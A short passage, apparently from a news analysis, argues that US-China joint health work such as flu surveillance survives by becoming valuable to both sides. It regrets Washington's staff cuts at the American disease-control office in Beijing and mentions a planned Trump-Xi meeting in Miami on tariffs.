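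The most reliable way to protect joint work is probably to make it so valuable that neither government wants to threaten to end it. Eight small projects are easier to cancel than one flu-surveillance network that warns both countries of outbreaks every winter. Joint work takes years of steady funding to become that valuable, and the American disease-control office in Beijing had reached that point before Washington cut most of its staff. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in Miami in December, mainly to settle tariffs and the future of their trade truce, which expires on 10 January. Neither leader has publicly asked to rebuild the office, although it would cost only a few million dollars a year and would not help China with its drones.
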